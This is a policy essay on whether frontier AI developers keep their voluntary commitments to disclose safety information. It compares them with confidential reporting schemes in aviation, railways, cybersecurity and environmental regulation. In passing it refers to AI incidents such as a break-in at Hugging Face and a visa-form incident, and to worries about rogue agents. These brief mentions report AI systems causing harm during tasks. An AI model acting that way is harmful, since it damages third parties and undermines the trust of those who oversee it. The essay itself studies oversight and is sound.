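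The sixth commitment is a fairer test, because the companies did promise to publish. All 16 described what their models can do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities also helps advertise it, while a safety evaluation may put customers off. I think the critics are right that most signatories had not shown they had kept their promise on this commitment.

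Some companies also claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Meta, for example, said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting because it gave governments no information beyond what was already public. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its promises, although readers still have to rely on the company's own account of those actions.

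### The Seoul frameworks

The sixteen Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. In these, they were to define the severe risks they anticipated and say when they might decide not to release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published versions before the Seoul summit, so they had to do little more than continue. Others published theirs as the Paris summit approached. xAI had only a draft by the summit and did not publish its full framework until August 2025.

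Two signatories, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), had still published nothing two years after Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, examined only seven of the original sixteen signatories, so the total may be higher.

A published framework may commit a company to little. At the Paris summit, Lisa Soder of Interface, a policy research group, complained of language such as "we may decide" to share information with governments (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Under Google's framework, for example, the company will "aim to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, Google judges that the model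 poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and sharing would make frontier AI safer. Google makes all of these judgements itself, so it could follow the framework without ever notifying an authority.

The frameworks also cover different things. Sara Hooker of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, told the same summit that her company had focused on privacy, security and how models work across languages, while others wrote about "sci fi, long-term risks". An official comparing the two kinds of framework would have trouble deciding which company was safer.

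By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. That may be right about safety, but a company that openly publishes a weaker pledge is still disclosing something important to the public.

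### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and let the public use it immediately. About three weeks later it published a short model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, and it added fuller results at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5.

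A month later, Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that campaigners were worried about Google's "novel way to release new models". He also reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were still sharing models with government testers in the United States and Britain.

Both sides could be right about the facts, since UK AISI may have had useful access to the model while the public had no safety results. The Seoul commitments don't say how soon a company must publish its findings on each new model, so the argument comes down to whether an experimental release counts as a release. I think Google's "experimental" label is a poor excuse for the delay, because a model's risks depend on what it can do and who can use it, and anyone could use this one. But the critics were accusing Google of missing a deadline that the commitments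 don't set.

### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute published the summer 2026 edition of its index in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

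| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Answered the survey? | Seoul framework | OECD report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | Yes | Published | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | Yes | Published | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | Yes | Published | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Yes | Published | No |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | Yes | Signed, unpublished | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | No | Did not sign | No |
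| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No | Published | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | No | Did not sign | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | No | Signed, unpublished | No |

(OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the institute's own table and a C+ in its text.)

The three leaders did better on information sharing than overall. This fits the White House study, in which the same three companies ranked highest. They may still not tell outsiders everything important. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said outsiders finished testing only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

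*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies also answered the survey for the winter 2025 edition. Since then, Meta has started answering and risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI has stopped and fallen from fourth to seventh. The reviewers had other reasons for these changes, such as Meta's more detailed framework and the large gaps in xAI's testing. But the index uses the answers as evidence, and whether a company answered is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so the scores partly measure how willing companies are to cooperate with the index.

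Another of those ten indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can be open about its incidents and still disagree with that statement. The reviewers also include David Krueger, the campaigner who did not want to celebrate OpenAI for disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. I would therefore put more weight on the individual findings than on the letter grades, though none of this makes the evidence wrong, and the institute publishes most of it.

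Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, so outsiders can test them without asking. But outsiders still can't see the results of Mistral's own tests or what has gone wrong inside the company.

### Who has promised to report incidents

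The most useful indicator for this subject in the Future of Life Institute's index covers serious-incident reporting and government notifications. For the winter 2025 edition, the institute looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, and Google had promised to "aim to share" information with government.

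By June 2026 Anthropic had published a procedure for detecting incidents, assembling a response team and reporting to the authorities within legal deadlines. Meta had said it would give authorities summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, "as appropriate". Both closely follow California's SB 53, and Anthropic's document cites that law and the EU AI Act. The clearest improvement in the companies' written policies came after lawmakers had required something similar, which gives some support to people who want a legal duty to disclose.

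OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. SB 53 already required it to report some incidents to California, so it was presumably describing its own policy and not its legal obligations. A company without such a policy may still disclose voluntarily, as OpenAI's disclosures that summer would show. But its staff have no rule about whom to notify when they discover an incident, and an overseer has no commitment to hold the company to.

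OpenAI has been much more forthcoming about misuse by its customers. Between February 2024 and February 2026, it published nine reports on how it had caught people misusing its models, including state-backed hackers and covert propagandists. Anthropic and Google have published similar reports. These reports help other companies look for the same attackers, but they are also easier to publish than an account of the company's own model doing something it shouldn't, because they describe the company catching someone else's wrongdoing.

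The grades can reveal little about private channels. Z.ai got a D for information sharing in 2026, although it had told the institute for the previous edition that it had points of contact at government agencies and a procedure for reaching them within 24 hours. The public cannot see whether Z.ai has ever used that procedure. Some of this contact may not be voluntary, because Chinese law requires AI providers to report unlawful content to the authorities.

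### The transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The indicators cover what developers disclose about the data and computing power used to build a model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

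The fall in the average transparency score from 2024 to 2025 may partly reflect changes in the scoring and in the companies covered. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Adding companies did not cause those two drops, but the harder indicators may account for part of them. The decline also fits the view that companies disclose less once the threat of regulation fades, since Trump took office in January 2025 and opposed new rules. Testing the effect of that political change would require scoring the 2024 documents again with the 2025 indicators.

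*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney 14 each. On the White House commitments, IBM had scored 53% and Meta 67%. The results differ so much because the two assessments measure different things. A company can publish a great deal about its training data and nothing about its incidents, though information about incidents would be more useful to an overseer worried about rogue agents.

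Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored thirteen companies on transparency. Seven of them, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, prepared their own reports for the researchers. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports tended to score above average. They may be more open in general, or it may just be easier for them to find their own documents.

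### Who answered the OECD

Before the OECD's reporting framework opened in February 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that agreed to submit reports by 15 April. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, but most of them do not train frontier models. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found substantive reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none from Meta, xAI or Mistral. It also found none from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, but noted that these three companies are not based in a G7 country.

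Meta and xAI are the most important American developers not taking part in the OECD framework. No one has shown that either broke a promise to the OECD by not joining. The big developers that have joined so far were already the most willing to publish, which limits how much the framework can add.

It is less clear whether companies update their answers. For all three American developers that reported, the institute cites answers from 2025, although it was collecting material more than a year after those answers were due. The developers may have updated them since. If they haven't, the answers describe risk management for models they have long since replaced. The OECD could make this clear by showing the date of each company's last update next to its name.

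Developers complain that every new scheme means another form to fill in. Peter Sarlin, who co-founded the Finnish AI company Silo AI, told the Paris summit that voluntary commitments were adding complexity for the people who have to carry them out. Hooker was also unsure how useful the commitments would be, but she liked the OECD's standard questions.

### Missing, late and empty reports

Complaints that companies haven't kept their promises may refer to quite different problems. Mistral did not publish the framework it promised in Seoul. Google published its Gemini results after the public had started using the model. A company can also publish a document on time that commits it to very little, for example by saying that it "may" tell the government about a danger.

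Anyone with a list of signatories can check whether a report is missing. Lateness is easy to check only if there was a deadline, and companies accepted few of those, including the Paris summit and the OECD's 15 April deadline. Only an expert can tell whether a report lacks substance, and even an expert may not know what the company left out. The institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

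Pressure to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If campaigners count how many companies have a framework, a company can satisfy them with a vague one. If they demand a model card on launch day, they may get a short card that omits the difficult results, which may be published later or not at all. A legal deadline with a fine would probably prevent most missing and late reports, but it would do much less about empty ones unless somebody with access to the company's records checked them.

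### What public scores leave out

All three scorings rely mainly on what companies say publicly and partly on surveys, so they miss most of what companies tell CAISI and UK AISI in confidence.

In the White House study, two companies out of 16 earned the point for sharing information with government. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the other 14 also shared such information but published no evidence of it. The true share of companies would then be

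(2 + 14*f*) / 16

The share is 12.5% if none of them did, 56% if half did, and 100% if all did. Public evidence cannot narrow this range. The true figure could be below 12.5%, because OpenAI and Anthropic received their points for signing agreements, not for anything they are known to have sent.

Public scores can also rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. The first tells CAISI about nine and publishes one of them. The second publishes four and tells CAISI nothing more. The second looks more open to the public, but CAISI learns about more than twice as many incidents from the first. If the first developer then published the other eight incidents it had reported, its public score would rise even though CAISI had learned nothing new.

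Supporters of a legal duty therefore overstate their case if they cite the 53% average as proof that companies broke half their promises. The sixth commitment gives them stronger evidence, because companies promised to publish and only five earned the point for safety evaluations. Supporters of confidential disclosure can reply that a poor public score doesn't show that a company was secretive with its overseer. But they can't show that the company was frank unless it or the overseer later reveals what information they exchanged, as happened with CAISI and ChatGPT Agent.

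CAISI and UK AISI could narrow the gap without revealing secrets by each publishing a list of the models they had received, with the dates of access and release but not the findings. The public learned that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before its release only because a newspaper found out.

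## Does protection from punishment bring fuller reports? Evidence from aviation, railways and cybersecurity

Outsiders know little about what AI developers tell their overseers in confidence. Other industries have run confidential reporting systems for decades, and their records give some evidence on whether people report more, and more frankly, to a body that cannot punish them. American aviation has one of the oldest and largest of these systems.

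### From the regulator to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning on (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

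The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can fine them or suspend their licences, started a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. It offered to waive discipline for people who reported an incident promptly, unless the incident involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. It also promised not to use a report against the person who sent it. People in aviation still had "misgivings" about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written in about 1995 by Reynard, the director of the system that took over. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA recognised its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme.

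The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot penalise pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, its first quarterly report. The FAA's promises were much the same before and after the transfer. The main change was who received the reports, so the transfer is a fairly direct test of whether a separate receiver helps. However, Reynard gives no count of reports under the FAA's own programme, so his account is good evidence that people distrusted the regulator but doesn't show how many extra reports the transfer brought in.

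### How the protection works

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a form describing what happened. The form includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens next:

1. NASA screens the report. It forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still in them.
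2. If the description is unclear, an analyst can use the strip to contact the pilot and ask for more detail.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then deletes everything else that could identify the people involved.
4. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not ask NASA who sent a report or use the report in an enforcement action. The FAA turned this promise into a regulation in 1979, and said in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

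The second is a waiver of penalties. If the FAA learns of the altitude violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot can prove they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The waiver also requires that the violation was inadvertent, that it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and that the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

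The FAA narrowed the waiver of penalties in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters needed it at all. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thought that a reporting system might succeed without such a waiver but would need a limit on how officials use the reports.

The use limit lowers the chance that a report will hurt the pilot, and the waiver adds a reward for sending it. The waiver, which requires proof of having reported, is valuable only because the FAA does punish pilots, for instance by suspending their licences. The aviation system is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people are franker when nobody can punish them. It pairs a body that receives reports but has no enforcement powers with a regulator that has them, so it also fits the view that disclosure needs a threat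 or reward behind it.

### What two million reports show

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. People clearly use the system, but the count is a poor measure of how frank they are. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded much of the industry.

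Most of the reports also reach NASA indirectly. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a government filing from September 2025, estimates that the system receives 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward 107,100 of these, or 85%, from their own reporting programmes. Much of the total therefore depends on whether staff trust their employer's programme as well as NASA.

The count also doesn't show whether flying is getting safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 aircraft stray from their altitude in one year and crews report 20% of the cases, so NASA receives 200 reports. Ten years later only 500 aircraft stray, but crews report half the cases, so NASA receives 250 reports, more than before, even though flying has become safer. The Federal Aviation Administration warns users of the database that the reports should generally not be used to measure trends, because nobody investigates most of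 them and people report only some of the events they could. It considers the reports much better for spotting hazards that somebody should look into.

The contents of the reports are better evidence of frankness. Reynard wrote that more than 70% of the 297,000 reports received by the mid-1990s described human errors, and that most reporters readily admitted their own. He believed compulsory systems could bring in more reports, but that these tended to be superficial. He ran a voluntary system and did not compare the two directly, so I treat this as an informed opinion. Still, tens of thousands of people admitted mistakes in writing to a government agency, and I doubt many would have done so if the agency could have suspended their licences.

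The reports have also led to changes. After NASA sent an alert in 2023 about a confusing area of pavement at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport replied that the area met the standards but said it would enlarge the painted "X" there and move it closer to the runway edge. An inspector checking for violations would have found nothing wrong. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, and it says its reports contributed to a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA cannot order such changes, and it accepts that the number of accidents it has prevented is "unknowable".

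### Close calls on the railways

The Federal Railroad Administration began a similar scheme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, as a pilot in 2007. An engineer who passes a stop signal, for example, can report it to a neutral agency, now NASA, which removes the names. A team of union representatives, managers and a federal inspector then looks for the cause and proposes a remedy. Workers usually fear their own employer most, so the railroad must sign an agreement not to discipline them for what they report. The agreement also protects them from fines and from action by the regulator against an engineer's or conductor's certificate.

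*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers the first four sites, at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. Derailments fell at three of them. At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41%. At another, derailments fell by 30% and injuries by 18% while staff were using the system heavily. Disciplinary hearings became less frequent at two sites, and surveys showed a better safety culture at all four.

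The remedies are a plausible explanation. In one case, a team took several steps to stop trains from running through switches set against them, and by the midpoint of the evaluation the rate of derailments from that cause had halved. These results are stronger evidence than aviation's report counts, because the evaluators measured accidents. But the railroads had volunteered, and managers who agree to give up some of their power to discipline staff may well also be improving safety in other ways.

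The results looked less impressive once the scheme had spread. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that participating railroads had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time, and the comparison could not separate the scheme's effects from those of other safety measures. Reports fell by 64% from 2019 to 2020 as the pandemic cut services. By May 2024 they had not returned to their 2018 peak, even though more railroads had joined.

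The same evaluation shows that frank reports can still achieve little. Some review teams lacked the authority to carry out their proposals and had to persuade senior managers to pay for them. Of the 232 corrective actions that Multer and colleagues classified, 43.5% were administrative and only 15.5% were engineering changes. Written notices were the most common single remedy. Only one of the railroads studied formally tracked whether its remedies worked.

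### The freight railroads' promise

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month, all the Class I freight railroads, the largest in the country, promised to join the reporting system. They then argued with the unions and the government over discipline. The railroads wanted to keep the right to discipline some workers who reported, partly because they worried that a worker could escape punishment by reporting a violation that managers already knew about. The unions replied that workers would not report if managers could make exceptions.

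Aviation has much the same difficulty, because a pilot can also use the waiver after the FAA has learned of a violation from another source. The waiver's five-year condition limits how often one person can benefit. That seems to me a better compromise than letting an employer decide afterwards which reports deserve protection, since the worker can tell in advance whether the protection applies.

Norfolk Southern was the first large freight railroad to start, with a limited pilot in January 2024, and BNSF followed with one for its dispatchers. Both were much smaller than the promise had suggested. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes one such pilot, for engineers and conductors at three terminals of an unnamed railroad. The pilot was meant to last 12 months, but the railroad extended it to about 18.

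Workers there had formal protection, but members of the review teams said that staff doubted both the confidentiality of the system and the promise of no discipline. The railroad had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers had some reason to expect this one to end too. The number of reports varied between the terminals, and many reports had too little detail for the teams to analyse easily. The evidence comes from the first nine months, when trust may still have been growing. Even so, it is direct evidence that protection from punishment does not by itself bring full reports.

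The pilot program also failed to spread its lessons. One team found that staff were using outdated terminology, which created a safety problem, and corrected it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a correction there. A similar failure to share lessons had kept the warning from reaching TWA's pilots in 1974.

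### Sharing signs of a cyberattack

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that report, whereas the transport schemes mostly protect individual workers. Congress wanted companies to share cyber-threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from. The Act shields companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. It also bars federal and state agencies from using shared indicators in enforcement actions over a company's lawful activities.

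The Department of Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes cyber threat indicators between participants' computers. In September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the service had shrunk from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%. The inspector general attributed much of the fall in indicators to one federal agency that had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and criticised the lack of a plan to recruit and keep participants.

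A federal agency faces little risk from private lawsuits, so its departure provides almost no evidence about whether legal protection works. The loss of more than half the participants is more relevant, because the protection remained in force throughout. It suggests that protection removes one reason not to share but doesn't give a company a reason to start, or to keep paying staff to do it. Companies can also get indicators from commercial suppliers and industry groups, so they may not miss a government service they find unhelpful.

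The protection has become unreliable. Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and let it lapse on 30 September 2025. It revived the Act that November for less than three months, and later extended it only to 30 September 2026. A company's lawyers would be rash to base a long-term reporting policy on a protection that Congress renews a few months at a time. The bill to protect AI developers who share security risks through CAISI or the Frontier Model Forum would need to last much longer to reassure those lawyers.

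### Where protection worked

Protection worked best in aviation, where it covered the punishment that reporters feared and lasted long enough for them to trust it. NASA has received reports for fifty years, while the freight workers' pilot was due to end after one. Workers also learn whether to trust a promise of no discipline mainly by watching what happens to colleagues who rely on it. Some airlines' own programmes stopped for a time after staff and managers lost trust in each other, even though the FAA and NASA had changed nothing.

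People also need to see that their reports are used. Reynard thought that most would stop reporting otherwise. NASA returns the strip, publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports and sends alerts to people who can fix the problem. *NASA Reporting* credits much of the aviation system's success to an industry advisory committee that took part from the beginning. Participants in the cyber scheme had legal protection but evidently found too little reason to stay.

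The protection for aviation reports has defensible limits. It excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and the FAA can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere. Existing duties to report also still apply. These limits support combining a legal duty to report serious AI incidents with protection for voluntary reports.

### How far the comparison reaches

According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025), some researchers would apply controls from other dangerous industries to AI with only minor changes, while others would choose different tools for different kinds of harm. For disclosure, AI differs enough from aviation that I would copy parts of the aviation system but not expect the same results.

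| | Aviation | Railways | Cyber-threat sharing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individual staff | Individual staff | Companies and agencies | A few companies |
| What they report | Mistakes and hazards | Close calls | Signs of an attacker | Model weaknesses and incidents |
| What they fear | FAA penalties | Discipline, loss of a certificate | Lawsuits, regulators | Lawsuits, regulators, delayed launches |
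| Can the receiver hide who reported? | Yes | Usually | Partly | Hardly ever |
| Volume | About 126,000 reports a year | About 4,000 reports a year | Down 93% from 2020 to 2022 | Unpublished |

AI disclosure differs from aviation reporting most in who makes the reports. NASA notes that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. A pilot who admits a mistake risks losing a licence, while an AI developer may risk a lawsuit, a delayed launch and its reputation with customers. Removing the developer's name would rarely help, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a useful description of an incident would usually reveal which one was responsible. Even on the railways, Multer and colleagues found that confidentiality was a problem at smaller companies. An AI developer would therefore have to rely on limits on how the overseer uses its report, without the anonymity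 that reassures pilots.

An engineer at an AI company is in a position more like a pilot's. A neutral body could accept near-miss reports directly from engineers, which would make it harder for management to leave out bad news, and could remove the engineers' names. But a report detailed enough to be useful might reveal trade secrets, and if only five people worked on the experiment, their manager could easily guess who wrote it. The company would need to promise not to retaliate, as the railroads have to, and staff might doubt the promise for the same reasons.

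Aviation also produces many small events that resemble each other. Reynard's staff found that seemingly trivial reports could reveal an important problem when read together. If two crews misread the same approach to an airport, that is good evidence that its design is confusing. Publicly known AI incidents are rarer and more varied, and a developer may retrain or replace the model before a second example appears. Companies may well have thousands of minor near misses in their agents' logs, which would make the aviation method more useful, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

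The large number of reports also makes up for some of aviation's weak verification. NASA's analysts may not question other people to check a reporter's story, but they often receive several accounts of the same event and can compare them. An incident inside an AI company may have only one account, written by the company. That makes an unverified report more dangerous, especially if the company has described a serious failure as minor.

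Aviation's protection would not cover the events that worry AI overseers most. NASA sends accident reports to investigators with the names attached. Anthropic's visa-form incident resembles a near miss, but the Hugging Face break-in is more like an accident because it harmed another company. Aviation therefore provides evidence for protecting reports of near misses, but no evidence that a company would be frank about a disaster if the government promised not to punish it.

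Finally, NASA works alongside a strong regulator. The FAA pays for the reporting system, grants the waiver, and can order changes that NASA can only suggest. It also finds violations by other means, so a pilot who stays silent risks being caught without a waiver. CAISI has no comparable partner. The FTC could promise leniency, but it does not license AI developers or routinely inspect their models. If Congress gave a regulator the power to penalise unsafe development, that regulator could offer developers a meaningful waiver. Federal officials now have much less to waive than the FAA does, so a copy of the aviation system would offer developers confidentiality but only a small part of the incentive that pilots have to report.

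## Do threats and rewards sustain voluntary programmes? Evidence from environmental and nuclear regulation

Pilots have good reason to report to NASA because doing so can protect them from licence suspension by the Federal Aviation Administration. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can reduce fines for companies that report their own pollution violations. Other American programmes have asked companies for information or better conduct with much weaker threats or rewards. Their records help to test whether voluntary disclosure lasts only when a threat or reward supports it.

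### Companies that turn themselves in

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that discovers it has broken an environmental law can report itself and have certain penalties reduced or waived. In return, it must commit to policing itself from then on, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. The policy can show whether the threat of being caught makes companies more forthcoming, but not what a body without enforcement powers would achieve, because the EPA can inspect plants and fine their owners.

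Short and Toffel (2008) compiled a comprehensive data set on the policy for *Coerced Confessions* and found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if the agency had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for extra scrutiny. An earlier working paper from the project, *Turning Themselves In*, found that larger plants also reported more often.

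The working paper also compared two protections that some states offer. Immunity spares a company the penalty for a violation it reports, while audit privilege keeps its internal audit documents out of court. The paper found some evidence that immunity encouraged reporting, but none that privilege did. Audit privilege is much like a use limit, so this result gives some reason to doubt that confidentiality alone would make AI developers candid. But a state's privilege law may offer little protection against a federal agency, and companies may have ignored it for that reason.

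The main weakness of this research is that inspectors tend to go where they expect to find violations. Suppose that 40 of 100 inspected plants and 10 of 100 uninspected ones have broken the law, and that half the violators in each group report themselves. The inspected plants would then file 20 reports and the uninspected ones five, even though violators in both groups are equally likely to report. Researchers can adjust for a plant's known record, but not for violations that nobody has found.

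The number of reports is also a poor measure of their importance. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, concluded that companies typically used the policy to report minor violations. The reporting condition would lead one to expect this.

The policy did have some useful effects after companies reported. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators moved enforcement resources away from companies that had disclosed violations. Those that had also committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so they seem to have deserved the lighter treatment. In a 2008 version of the study, however, the evidence held only for plants with clean past records. An overseer that reduces scrutiny whenever a company discloses a violation could therefore be too lenient with the companies that most need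 watching.

### A survey of nanomaterials

In January 2008 the EPA asked companies for information about their nanoscale materials, which are substances engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. These can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, and the agency knew little about which ones were on the market. Its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program consisted of a Basic Program, in which companies handed over information they already had, and an In-Depth Program, in which they would help plan new research on particular materials.

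The EPA did threaten possible regulation. *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*, its web page inviting companies to take part, said that after about two years the agency would consider using its powers under the Toxic Substances Control Act. But Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, complained that the agency had ignored stakeholders' advice to write mandatory reporting rules at the same time. The stakeholders had also wanted to limit the basic part of the programme to six months. As it was, companies could stay out and wait to see whether a rule ever came.

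By 8 December 2008, 29 companies or associations had submitted information on 123 materials, and seven more had promised to, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes NMSP Interim Report*. Only four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part. The EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market had gone unreported, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Hibernation*. Nearly two-thirds of the chemical substances on which such materials are based also went unreported.

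EPA nonetheless concluded in its *NMSP Interim Report* that the programme "can be considered successful", while admitting that many gaps in the health and safety data remained. Environmental Defense Fund objected in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* that the submissions contained little safety data and that companies had claimed confidentiality for much of what they submitted.

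Reporting could also get a company into trouble. The agency identified 18 materials in the submissions that might legally be new chemicals, for which the manufacturer should have given notice before starting production, according to Technology Law Source's *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009). A company that had stayed out would not have drawn attention to the problem. The Frontier Model Forum worries that reporting could get AI developers into trouble too.

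The threat eventually became a rule. EPA (2015) proposed mandatory reporting six years after the interim report, citing the low coverage of about 10% of materials. Under the final rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, companies generally do not have to resubmit information they gave voluntarily. That is fair to the volunteers, but it spared them little more than some paperwork, while companies that stayed out avoided reporting for several years.

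Britain had even less success with a voluntary nanomaterials scheme that ran from 2006 to 2008. It drew only about a dozen submissions, and the government did not follow it with a compulsory register of its own.

Neither country had a comparison group, so nobody can say how many companies would have reported under a firmer threat. Still, the American programme missed most of the market even though it asked mainly for information that companies already had. The EPA could estimate how much it was missing because it had a rough estimate of how many materials were on sale. Officials who receive AI incident reports have no estimate of how many incidents occur.

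### Reported reductions and rising emissions

The voluntary greenhouse gas registry had more participants, but their reports were misleading. Congress created the registry in 1992 so that companies and others could report their emissions, their reductions or both to the Department of Energy. Through the 2004 reporting year, 417 entities had done so, according to the department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006).

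The law offered companies a modest reward. They could use the information in the registry to demonstrate the reductions they had achieved (U.S. Code, 1992), which would help them if customers cared about emissions or if Congress later gave credit for early cuts. Those who submitted reports had to certify the accuracy of their own information.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) models how a company decides how much to cut its emissions and how much to disclose, given economic and political incentives. It then compares the reductions companies reported with their actual emissions. Participants disclosed selectively, which let them increase their emissions while reporting reductions. Non-participants cut their emissions more, according to a summary published with the paper.

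A company could do this without writing anything false. Suppose a power company refits one plant and cuts emissions there by 100,000 tons, but burns more coal at its other plants and adds 300,000 tons. It can report only the refit and truthfully certify that the report is accurate, even though its total emissions have risen by 200,000 tons.

The study is strong evidence on selective disclosure because the researchers could check companies' reports against an independent measure of emissions. It doesn't show that joining the registry made companies pollute more, because companies with growing emissions may have been keener to put good news on record.

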